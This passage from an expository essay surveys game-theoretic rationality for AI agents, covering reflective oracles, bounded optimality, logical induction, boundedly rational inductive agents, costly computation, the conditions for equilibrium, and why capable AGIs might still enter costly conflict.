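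Ideal players who reason about each other can therefore exist without contradiction, but they have to randomise in games like matching pennies, and they need answers that no ordinary program can reliably compute. They must also get those answers from the same oracle, a requirement that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share something similar. MIRI adds that these agents still need unlimited processing power and still know every consequence of their beliefs. The oracle gives bounded agents no way to achieve this logical omniscience.

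More computing power would let an agent search further for an oracle, so in principle it could approach this version of the ideal. But the agent would never know how close it was, because any answer in its table might still change. Two agents that stopped at different points could also hold different tables and so fail to coordinate in the up-down game.

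## What can be proved about players with limited computing power?

No real agent has a reflective oracle, so other researchers ask what rationality could mean for agents that a computer can run. They compare an agent with a stated class of competing strategies, such as all programs that a certain machine can run, and call it rational if nothing in the class beats it in a specified way. Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency is similar but compares an agent with an observer. Defining the class of competitors exactly lets researchers prove theorems, including some about what an agent gains from more computing power.

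### The best program for a given machine

A chess program might always find the right move but take 10^50 times too long. Such a program would still meet the standard of rationality common in AI research, which Russell and Subramanian (1995) criticise for this reason in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Having the program work out how long to think doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation takes time too. They therefore judge whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better in its environment. Suppose a machine must answer questions within a second. One program always finds the right answer but takes 1.5 seconds, while another takes half a second and is right 80% of the time. The second program is better on this machine, but the first is better on a machine twice as fast.

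The definition requires nothing impossible of the agent, but someone still has to find the best program. Finding it is harder in a game, because Ann's best program depends on Bob's and his depends on hers.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces logical omniscience with a standard for beliefs that a computer can meet. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices while a slow process proves one theorem after another. A trader, which is a program that sees the prices and places orders, exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. For example, if the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each one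 once the proof appears. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit, and the paper gives a program that meets this standard. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor's probability that a distant digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to claims but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues report that having an agent choose the option with the highest expected utility according to those probabilities fails, because the agent has trouble judging what would have happened if it had chosen differently, as in the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills.

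### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the rewards an agent receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and it tries only to do well in the current round.

A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The theory starts from a class of hypotheses, which could be all three-layer neural networks, all 8-megabyte programs or all programs within a time limit. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" for that class meets two conditions:

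- **No overestimation.** Over many rounds, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by taking the options it recommends. The hypothesis must then fail, in the sense that its total reward in the tests falls further and further below its total promises, without limit.

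Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 has no hypotheses to test, because none can promise more than 1. Meeting both is harder. If following a hypothesis yields the rewards it promises, coverage forces the agent's estimates up to the level of those rewards, and the ban on overestimation then forces the agent's actual rewards up as well. This is how the agent learns to take the certain 1/2 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

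### Betting on the digits of π

Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a certain payment x and a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. In round 40, this is roughly the trillionth digit. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no proof that anyone can, or cannot, guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. They assume that the agent can't predict these digits and that half of them are 1s. The agent should then take the bet when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above 1/2. The two conditions lead to this behaviour as follows:

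1. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. It keeps its promise exactly, so it can never fail its tests. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least x in all but finitely many rounds.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Because the bet pays 0.5 on average, the hypothesis gains about 0.01 per test and doesn't fail either. The agent's estimate must therefore also be at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
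3. In the long run, then, the agent's estimates are at least the larger of x and a number as close to 1/2 as one likes.
4. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high. If it can't predict the digits, it can achieve this only by choosing the better option in nearly every round.

For example, suppose x alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. The table shows the average rewards for different ways of playing.

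| Player | When x is 0.3 | When x is 0.8 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always takes the payment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Boundedly rational inductive agent, in the long run | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Logically omniscient player | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.775 |

The omniscient player does better because she knows each digit and takes the bet only when the digit is 1. The theory doesn't require a bounded agent to match her. It also doesn't require the agent to bet sensibly from the start, because both conditions concern only the long run.

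### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one. The agent keeps an account for each hypothesis and adds a small allowance to it in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. It then subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward it receives.

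One suitable allowance in round n is 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i. The allowances in a round add up to at most about 1.64/n. No hypothesis can bid more than its balance, so no account can fall below zero, and the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance paid out so far. That total is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 a round, and about 23.7 after a million rounds, or 0.00002 a round. The agent's average overestimation therefore shrinks towards zero.

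The auction also ensures coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate but doesn't win, it could not afford its promise. Its allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so it can stay short of money only by losing an unlimited amount in tests.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses and x is always 0.6. Hypothesis 1 recommends the bet on π and promises 0.9, while hypothesis 2 recommends the payment and promises 0.6. After a few rounds, hypothesis 1 has to bid at least 0.6 to win. It receives 0.5 on average, so each win uses up at least 0.1 of its allowances on average. Those allowances total about 7.5 over the first 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over the first million. It therefore wins, on average, fewer than 100 of the first 1,000 rounds and fewer than 200 of the first million. In the other rounds, the agent takes the 0.6.

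### Why an agent can't cover every strategy as complex as itself

A program runs in time O(g(t)) if, from some round onwards, the number of steps it takes in round t is at most some fixed multiple of g(t). If g(t) is t², programs that take 3t² or 500t² steps qualify, but one that takes t³ steps doesn't.

If the class contains every hypothesis that runs in time O(g(t)), the auction needs slightly more time than that, because it has to run more and more of these hypotheses as the rounds go on. The extra factor must grow without limit, but it can grow extremely slowly. It could be the number of digits in t, which is 7 after a million rounds and 10 after a billion.

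Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent can't avoid needing extra time. Their theorem has two assumptions. The class must contain all hypotheses that run in time O(g(t)), and there must be infinitely many rounds in which the agent has at least two options and estimates less than 1. An agent that covers the class then can't itself run in time O(g(t)). The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent did run in time O(g(t)). A hypothesis could then copy the agent's calculation within the same time limit.
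2. Whenever the agent has two or more options and estimates less than 1, let this hypothesis recommend an option the agent doesn't choose and promise a reward of 1. In all other rounds, let it promise 0.
3. The hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, so the agent must test it and it must fail.
4. The agent never takes the recommended option in a round where the hypothesis promises 1. In the other rounds the hypothesis promises 0, so the reward can't be lower than the promise. The hypothesis never fails, so the agent doesn't cover the class.

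The theorem implies that two agents of this kind with comparable time limits can't each cover every strategy as complex as the other, although this is an inference and not a result in the paper. Suppose Ann and Bob both run in time O(g(t)). To cover every strategy as complex as Bob, Ann would have to cover all hypotheses that run in O(g(t)). The theorem rules this out because she runs in O(g(t)) herself, and the same goes for Bob. If Ann's time limit is higher by a factor that grows without bound, she can cover every strategy at Bob's level, but he can't cover every strategy at hers.

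The inference has two exceptions, which follow from the theorem's assumptions and its proof:

- An agent may estimate 1 in almost every round. It can do this without overestimating only if it gets the highest possible reward nearly every time. In the up-down game, with payoffs scaled so that up with left gives each player 1, Ann can always go up and Bob can always go left. No hypothesis can promise either of them more. In matching pennies, they can't both do this, because one player loses whenever the other wins.
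- An agent may use random numbers that the hypotheses can't access. The proof fails in this case because no hypothesis can copy the agent's choices.

Doubling Ann's speed doesn't help here, unlike in the earlier argument about two programs with equal budgets, because O(g(t)) ignores constant factors. But covering every strategy of a given complexity is much more than Ann needs to play well against Bob. She can cover any finite list of hypotheses within her time limit, and a short list may be enough.

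### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Oesterheld and colleagues also study what happens when two of these agents play the same game against each other repeatedly. Their result depends on each player's pure-strategy maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself with a single fixed choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, both players get 65 if they cooperate and 35 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10. Defecting guarantees at least 35 and cooperating only 10, so the maximin payoff is 35.

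If an outcome, or a mixture of outcomes, gives each player strictly more than her maximin payoff, then for any two classes of hypotheses there are agents that cover them and whose play settles as close to that outcome as one likes. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems. Conversely, each agent's long-run average payoff is at least its maximin payoff, provided its class includes the simplest hypotheses.

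Mutual cooperation gives each player 65, so two such agents can settle close to it. This is surprising because defecting always earns more in the current round, and each agent cares only about that round, not about being punished later.

In the proof, the payoffs are divided by 100 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and both agents always estimate 0.5. In 90% of rounds, they both cooperate and test nothing. In the other 10%, one agent tests an action while the other makes the choice that is worst for the tester. Ann and Bob are the tester equally often, and the tested action is equally often cooperating or defecting.

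Consider a hypothesis that tells Ann to defect and promises her 1. She tests it only when Bob is also defecting, so it earns 0.35 and falls further behind its promises each time. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises more than 0.5 earns only 0.1 in its tests. Every hypothesis that promises more than Ann's estimate therefore fails. Her average reward is

0.9 × 0.65 + 0.025 × (0.1 + 0.35 + 1 + 0.35) = 0.63,

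which is above her estimate of 0.5, so she doesn't overestimate. If tests are rarer, play comes closer to constant cooperation.

The two agents must choose their test rounds together, using random numbers that the hypotheses can't predict. Otherwise, a hypothesis could recommend defecting only in the rounds when Bob was going to cooperate, and Ann would never test it in those rounds. The theorem therefore shows that a pair of agents can be designed to cooperate while meeting the standard, but not that two agents built separately would do so.

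The standard is also much weaker than equilibrium. Suppose a win in matching pennies pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Any fixed choice could lose every time, so the maximin payoff is 0. The theorem then allows a pair of agents in which Ann wins 90% of rounds and Bob 10%, although Bob could win half by flipping a coin.

Oesterheld and colleagues considered a stricter standard that would require players to randomise. Under this standard, a player minimises regret, which is how much more it would have received from the best alternative. They object that this can lower rewards. In one example, option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 plus p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses option 1. Option 2 gives p/4 more than option 1. An agent that always chooses option 1 gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 gets only 0.25 but has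 no regret, because both options then give the same reward. Minimising regret therefore gives the agent a third of the reward it could have had. Problems in which payoffs depend on the agent's own probabilities are unusual, but the theory was meant to handle them.

### When computing has a price

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), players can use as much computing as they like, but using it lowers their utility. Each player chooses a program, and her utility depends on her payoff in the game and on how much running time, memory or randomness the programs use. Suppose you can win $2 by correctly saying whether a large number is prime, lose $1,000 by getting it wrong, or take $1 without answering. An ideal player always works out the answer. If computing costs money, it is better to take the $1 once the number is so large that working out the answer costs more than the extra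 $1 you would win.

Such charges can remove every equilibrium from a game. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a draw pays 0. A program that always makes the same move costs 1, and a program that randomises costs 2. No pair of programs is then an equilibrium:

1. Suppose Ann's program randomises. Its average payoff is a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors each earn against Bob's program. At least one of those moves must therefore earn as much by itself. A program that always makes that move costs 1 less, so Ann should switch to it.
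2. The same is true of Bob, so neither player randomises in equilibrium.
3. If neither randomises, at least one of them isn't winning. That player can switch to the fixed move that wins, at no extra cost.

The argument works for any extra penalty for randomising, however small. But if the extra penalty is only 0.001 and both players mix the three moves evenly, neither can gain more than 0.001 by switching. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no extra penalty and the players choose from a finite set of non-random programs. A smaller penalty should therefore bring players closer to ordinary equilibrium, which fits Foster's finding that language models mixed their choices far better when they used a random-number tool.

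In Halpern and Pass's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a smaller penalty for computing can make both players worse off. Two players play a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Ideal players always defect. They would defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

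Now suppose that players incur a small payoff penalty for using memory. Tit for tat needs no memory, because a player sees the opponent's last move at the start of each round. Without the penalty, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds. Suppose there are 50 rounds and each round's payoff counts for 10% less than the previous one's. Defecting in the last round then adds only about 0.01 to a player's total payoff. If the penalty is larger than that, each player does best by playing tit for tat throughout, provided the other does too. The table shows each player's total payoff before any memory penalty.

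| Who pays for memory | Play in equilibrium | Ann's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cooperate throughout | 26.86 | 26.86 |
| Only Bob | Both cooperate until the last round, when Ann defects | 26.87 | 26.82 |
| Neither | Both always defect | −26.86 | −26.86 |

Ann gains almost nothing from free memory, and if Bob gets it too, both lose heavily. Earlier theorists had found that players with limited memory can cooperate. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's 1985 theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Halpern and Pass consider their own explanation of cooperation simpler, because the strategies in the earlier equilibria are complicated and need large machines. They suggest testing it by seeing whether people cooperate less when shown how many rounds remain.

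They also raise an objection to their own approach. A theorist who can choose the charges freely can make almost any behaviour an equilibrium, just as any behaviour fits some utility function. The theory makes predictions only if there is a separate reason to believe the charges are right, such as a measurement of how much time or memory a program uses.

### What more capability changes

An agent with more computing power can cover a larger class of hypotheses, which raises the reward it is sure to reach in the long run. In the π example, suppose the class includes programs with enough time to compute the 2^t-th digit. One of them recommends whichever option is worth more and promises exactly that amount. That promise is always met, so an agent that covers this program must earn at least 0.775 on average, as much as the omniscient player. But if computing the n-th digit takes about n steps,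 the time needed doubles every round, so a computer a million times faster could keep up for only about 20 more rounds.

More computing power doesn't let an agent work out how close it is to its long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every provable statement and every level below 100%, a day after which a logical inductor's probability for the statement stays above that level. Such a program would make it possible to decide which statements have proofs, and no program can do that.

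Larger classes of hypotheses also don't narrow down the possible outcomes when two boundedly rational inductive agents play each other, because the folk theorem holds for any classes. However many strategies Ann and Bob consider, there is a pair of agents that settles near mutual cooperation and another whose payoffs settle only slightly above those of mutual defection.

Halpern and Pass's players still have some of the ideal player's knowledge. It is common knowledge among them how much computation every program uses, and they find the best program without the search reducing their payoffs. Halpern and Pass suggest counting this search against payoffs as well, so that a player would begin with a few programs she understands and could give up some of her payoff to think of more. In such a model, a more capable player could consider more programs before having to act, but she might still not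 know which programs her opponent had thought of.

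## When can equilibrium analysis be trusted for AI agents?

An agent that doesn't know which programs its opponent has considered can't be sure what the opponent will do. Equilibrium requires players to be right about what the others will do, so an analyst who uses it to forecast the behavior of AI agents needs a reason to think the agents predict each other correctly.

### What ideal reasoning leaves open

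Common knowledge of rationality limits players to rationalizable strategies, but in many games, including matching pennies and the up-down game, every strategy is rationalizable. In matching pennies, Ann shows heads if she expects Bob to show heads. He would show heads if he expected tails from her, she would show tails if she expected tails from him, and he would show tails if he expected heads from her, which is where the chain began. In the up-down game, Ann should go up if she expects Bob to go left, and down if she expects him to go right. Two ideal players could therefore go up and right and get nothing.

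Games in which players take turns raise a further problem. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, which gives her 2 and Bob 1, or pass. Bob can then end it, which gives Ann 1 and himself 4, or pass back. Ann can then end it, which gives her 4 and Bob 3, or pass, after which the game is over and she gets 3 and Bob 6. By backward induction, Ann would end the game at her last move, so Bob would end it at his move, and Ann therefore ends it at once.

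But if Ann passes, Bob has seen a move that the theory rules out and has to revise his opinion of her. If he thinks the chance that she will pass again is more than one in three, he should pass too. Ann would then get 4 instead of 2, so passing may have been clever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute about such games. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued that common knowledge of rationality breaks down once play reaches a position that the theory excludes. Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward induction result, but his players judge every position without revising their opinions of each other after a surprise.

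### The conditions for equilibrium

Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out, also in 1995, what players have to know for equilibrium. They call a player's probabilities for the others' choices her conjecture. With two players, three things must be mutual knowledge, which means that each player knows them but need not know that the other does:

- the payoffs of the game,
- the rationality of both players,
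- the conjectures of both players.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies shows why:

1. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob will show heads. Her best response is heads.
2. Bob knows her conjecture, her payoffs and that she is rational, so he is certain she will show heads.
3. His best response is tails. Ann knows his conjecture, his payoffs and that he is rational, so she is certain he will show tails.
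4. This contradicts her 70% for heads.

Any figure other than 50% leads to a similar contradiction. At 50%, Ann has no reason to prefer either side, so Bob can't deduce what she will do.

The theorem concerns the players' beliefs and leaves their moves open. If Ann and Bob each think the other is 50% likely to show heads, either choice is a best response, and Ann may have firmly decided on heads. On this interpretation, the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe other people's uncertainty about a player, who need not randomize at all. An analyst who had checked all the theorem's conditions would still not know whether to expect heads or tails.

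If the players know each other's choices, neither needs to know that the other is rational. Suppose both are certain that Ann will go down and Bob right. Ann also thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob considers her equally likely to go up or down, in which case choosing right is a mistake, because left would be worth 1.5 to him and right only 0.5. Her doubt doesn't change her choice, because down is still her best response to right. If Bob has the same doubts about her, they play an equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality.

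With three or more players, Bob and Charles may disagree about what Ann will do, so no single conjecture about her can serve as her mixed strategy. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore added two stronger conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning they would have assigned the same probabilities to everything before receiving any private information. Under these conditions, Bob and Charles can't disagree about Ann.

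Capability alone doesn't give agents this knowledge. In the up-down game, Ann can't deduce from the payoffs and Bob's rationality that he expects her to go up. Reasoning and common knowledge of rationality are enough only when repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves each player a single strategy, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Critics have long asked how players who choose at the same moment could know each other's choices. One reply is that players form expectations from a shared history or culture, which is most convincing for coordination games. AI models trained on much of the same text may also share expectations, but this could be as true of weak models as of strong ones. Agents from different developers have less reason to start from the same probabilities.

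### Reaching equilibrium without deep reasoning

A population can reach equilibrium even if none of its members reasons. Suppose many simple programs play the up-down game in random pairs. Some always choose the first option (up or left) and the rest always choose the second. If a share x choose the first option, those programs earn 3x on average and the others earn 1 − x. Users keep replacing the programs that earn less with copies of the ones that earn more. If x starts above a quarter, all the programs end up choosing the first option and earning 3, but if it starts below a quarter, they all end up choosing the second and earning 1.

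An analyst who knew only the payoffs could predict that the population would probably settle on one of two equilibria, but not which one. In matching pennies, the population might not settle at all. When most hiders show heads, seekers who show heads become more common, which then favours hiders who show tails. In the standard model of this process, the shares of hiders and seekers showing heads circle around one half without settling there.

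Learning can also take agents to an equilibrium that none of them wants. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that each provide half of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse half. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality or plus 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other does best by replying with 5. Going one lower is the best reply to any quality above 0, so the agents keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and get 2.

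Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own payoff, would end up at 0. Since 0 is also the only rationalizable strategy, both deep reasoning and simple learning support the equilibrium forecast. People care only about the quality of the service, and each agent's payoff is always within 4 points of that quality, so developers who checked each agent separately might find little wrong with either.

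### A convergence theorem for reasoning agents

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on learning to play an equilibrium assumes that players always choose a best response to their beliefs, but language models often don't. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, replaces that assumption with a rule that he thinks describes language models better. The agent keeps a list of strategies that the opponent might be using and updates their probabilities after each round. It then picks one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. This resembles the Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues used.

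An agent that acts on a single guess loses something compared with one that weighs all the possibilities. If the probabilities on its list are p₁, p₂ and so on, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Kang proves that the loss is at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

With two strategies at 90% and 10%, the loss is at most 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is at most 0.02. The loss therefore approaches zero as the agent becomes certain of its opponent's strategy.

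The main result for these agents needs four assumptions:

- The players repeat the same game without end, and everyone sees all past moves.
- The game does not belong to a class that includes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.
- Each player has a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the one the opponent is really using. The evidence eventually rules out any other strategy on the list that would call for a different plan.
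- Each player carries out the plan it chose.

With probability 1, play then closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game from some round onward. The theorem does not limit how long this takes. Kang also studies agents that predict only the opponent's next move and reply to it. Under similar assumptions, they reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

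Kang tested the theory by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small, openly available language model from Alibaba, play each other in five games. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. The other three involved price promotions by rival firms, a helper whose recipient may shirk, and a seller who may deliver poor quality. Each game had 20 matches of at least 200 rounds, and he scored rounds 190 to 200.

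One version of the agent chose its moves directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. Another predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own in response. The third identified the opponent's likely strategy from a list and used simulations to pick the best plan against it. The agents knew the payoffs in some tests and had to learn them from noisy results in others. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the five games.

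| Test | Direct choice | Predict, then reply | Name a strategy, then simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action, known payoffs | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| One particular cooperative pattern, known payoffs | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium action, unknown payoffs | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| One particular cooperative pattern, unknown payoffs | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

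The scores for any equilibrium action are easy to achieve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of the four possible outcomes count, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The scores for the cooperative pattern are more impressive, but the prompt described the pattern and told the agents to expect the opponent to follow it. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions require correct beliefs about the opponent, and here the experimenter supplied those beliefs. Kang accepts that the result depends on favourable beliefs. The experiment used only one model, which always played itself, so it can't show whether more capable agents, or agents from different developers, would come closer to equilibrium.

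The assumption about the list is the hardest to meet outside the laboratory. The opponent is also learning, and its moves depend on its changing beliefs and random picks. A list of simple rules, such as "cooperate, and punish a defection for three rounds", is unlikely to include that behaviour exactly. This is the grain of truth problem again, and limiting players to a short list makes it worse. The theorem also excludes games like Foster's with the $80 prize, the type in which his language models were easiest to exploit.

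Even where the theorem applies, predicting that agents will play some equilibrium of the repeated game is a weak forecast because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, repeated games generally have a vast range of equilibria. Patient enough players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs, as long as no player gets less than the others could hold them to. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent defection can support cooperation, but constant defection is always an equilibrium too. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection in experiments.

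### What the standard game leaves out

Equilibrium analysis can also fail when the analyst models the wrong game. Software agents can do things that human players rarely can, and Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that game theory needs new foundations to describe such agents.

An AI agent may face a copy of itself. Suppose one such agent, Ann, plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program trained in nearly the same way, and believes it will choose as she does with probability q. If she treats her own choice as evidence about the copy's, cooperating is worth 65q + 10(1 − q) and defecting is worth 35q + 100(1 − q), so she should cooperate if q is above 75%. If she counts only what her choice causes, she should defect, because her choice has no effect on the copy's. Philosophers call these approaches evidential and causal decision theory and have argued over them for decades. Ordinary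 equilibrium analysis takes the causal approach, since it treats the players' choices as independent. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite learning methods that produce each type of behaviour, so the right forecast may depend on how the developers trained the agents.

Agents may also be able to read each other's code. Suppose Ann and Bob are now people who each submit a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program can read the other. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both get 65, and either of them would get at most 35 by switching to a different program. This is an equilibrium, but changing a single character in one program destroys cooperation.

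A more robust program cooperates with probability 1%, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its choice. When two copies of this program play, each runs the other, but each step has a 1% chance of ending the chain with "cooperate", so the chain ends after about 100 steps on average instead of running forever. Each program along the chain copies that answer, so both players cooperate. A program that always defected against this one would earn an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 35 = 35.65, well below the 65 from mutual cooperation.

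In both cases, the equilibrium is between the people who submit the programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this removes the need to explain how the programs should reason, but the designers have to be rational instead. The analysis also assumes that each designer knows what the submitted code will do, which is reasonable for a ten-line program but much less so for a language model with billions of parameters.

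Commitments also change the game. Two players may both gain by removing options in turn, as countries do when they destroy warheads step by step, even though having more options normally can't hurt a player. Each step must be small enough, and easy enough to verify, that neither side gains by stopping. Computing whether such a sequence exists is hard in general. However, if the players can also give up particular ways of randomising, they can always reach cooperation. An AI agent might do this by adding code that blocks certain mixed strategies.

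Simulation has a similar effect. Suppose Ann can give Bob $10, which triples to $30, and Bob can then send some of it back. In the standard analysis, Bob keeps everything, so Ann gives nothing. But suppose Ann first runs a simulation of Bob and gives the money only if the simulation returns $15. If Bob can't tell whether he is the simulation, he has to follow the same policy in both cases. Returning $15 leaves him with $15, while keeping everything means he never receives any money. In more complicated cases, Bob has to judge how likely he is to be a simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate that probability.

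### Why capable agents might still fight

A conflict is costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome, as is usually true of wars and strikes, where a settlement would leave everyone better off. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out conditions under which work on preventing conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's) would be worthwhile. One condition is that capability alone would not prevent costly conflict. Clifton argues for this in another essay in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which builds on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of war.

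Private information is one cause. Suppose Ann and Bob dispute a resource worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. Ann would win 80% of the time if Bob is weak and 20% if he is strong, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that he is weak. She makes one demand, which Bob can accept or fight:

- A weak Bob expects 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so he will let Ann take up to 90.
- A strong Bob expects 80 − 10 = 70, so he will let her take up to 30.
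- If Ann demands 90, she expects 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 66. If she demands 30, she gets 30.

Ann therefore demands 90, and they fight whenever Bob is strong. The fight leaves both worse off than if Ann had taken 20 and left Bob 80. Each has chosen a best response, so this is an equilibrium with a 30% chance of a fight. More deduction wouldn't help Ann, because she can't deduce whether Bob is strong. Bob could prevent the fight by proving that he is strong, but he may be unable to, or the proof might reveal a weakness that Ann could use.

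Two sides who know everything relevant may still fight if one can't commit to a promise. Suppose Ann and Bob are contesting a prize worth 100, and each loses 10 if they fight. Ann would win 70% of the time today, but Bob is growing stronger, and she would win only 30% next year. Attacking today is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to her. If she waits, Bob could get 60 by fighting next year, so he would leave her at most 40. She therefore attacks now, which leaves Bob with 20. Both would do better if he could bind himself to give her 65 next year, but she has no reason to trust a promise that can't be enforced.

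Agents that can bind themselves may still miscoordinate. Suppose Ann and Bob must divide 100, and each commits to accepting no less than 60 because each expects the other to settle for 40. They will fight. Neither commitment is a best response to the other, so this is not an equilibrium, and an analyst who considered only equilibria would miss this outcome.

Advanced AI agents might have ways to avoid conflict that people lack. Clifton suggests that they could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what a bargain requires, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But building more transparent agents takes time, and a rival might use that time to gain a decisive lead. AI systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other. Some agents may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are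 to fight is to run simulations that need a great deal of computing power.

Partial progress could even make things worse. An agent that can commit more credibly may also commit to more threats, and then carry them out. Fights can also occur because an agent doesn't see them as bad for itself. Training that rewards an agent for outscoring others, rather than for its own score, could favour agents willing to accept a lower score to harm a rival.

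Clifton claims that the list of causes of conflict is complete apart from a few implausible cases, but the argument is informal and covers only agents that maximise expected utility. Language models may not do that. If they don't, conflict can start in more ways, which strengthens the conclusion that capability alone isn't enough.

### Four uses of the analysis

How far to trust equilibrium analysis also depends on its purpose. Forecasting moves is the most demanding use, because the analyst must know which equilibrium the agents will play. Forecasting payoffs requires less in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. A worst-case bound is the payoff an agent can guarantee whatever the others do, so it requires no assumptions about their reasoning. The designer of a market or a treaty can also use equilibrium analysis to check whether anyone would gain by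 departing from the intended behaviour.

The table gives a verdict on each use in five kinds of situation.

| Situation | Forecast of moves | Forecast of payoffs | Worst-case bound | Design of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed two-player zero-sum game | Limited. Many moves may be equally good, and in chess or Go nobody can compute which they are. | Good if both sides play close to equilibrium or are well matched at the relevant skills. | Strong if someone has computed the strategy's exploitability, as with Cepheus. Winning records are no substitute. | Good if the game is small enough to solve, because its value shows whether the rules favour one side. |
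| Repeated play among equals | Poor. Many patterns of cooperation and punishment are equilibria. | Poor. The theory usually gives only a wide range. | Good but modest. A player can secure her one-round guarantee in every round. | Useful for checking whether cooperation can last, though it doesn't show that agents will cooperate. |
| Unequal ability | Poor. The weaker agent makes mistakes, and the stronger one may leave equilibrium to exploit them. | Poor. The stronger agent may win far more than the equilibrium value. | Strong for a weaker agent that can carry out a safe strategy, such as flipping a coin, unless the stronger one has options outside the model. | Risky. A stronger agent may find moves that the designer didn't include. |
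| One-shot coordination | Poor without a shared convention. Ideal players can miss every equilibrium. | Poor. In the up-down game each player may get 3, 1 or 0. | Valid but weak. Ann can guarantee only 0.75 on average in the up-down game. | Good. It shows which outcomes would hold once everyone expected them, so the designer can announce one. |
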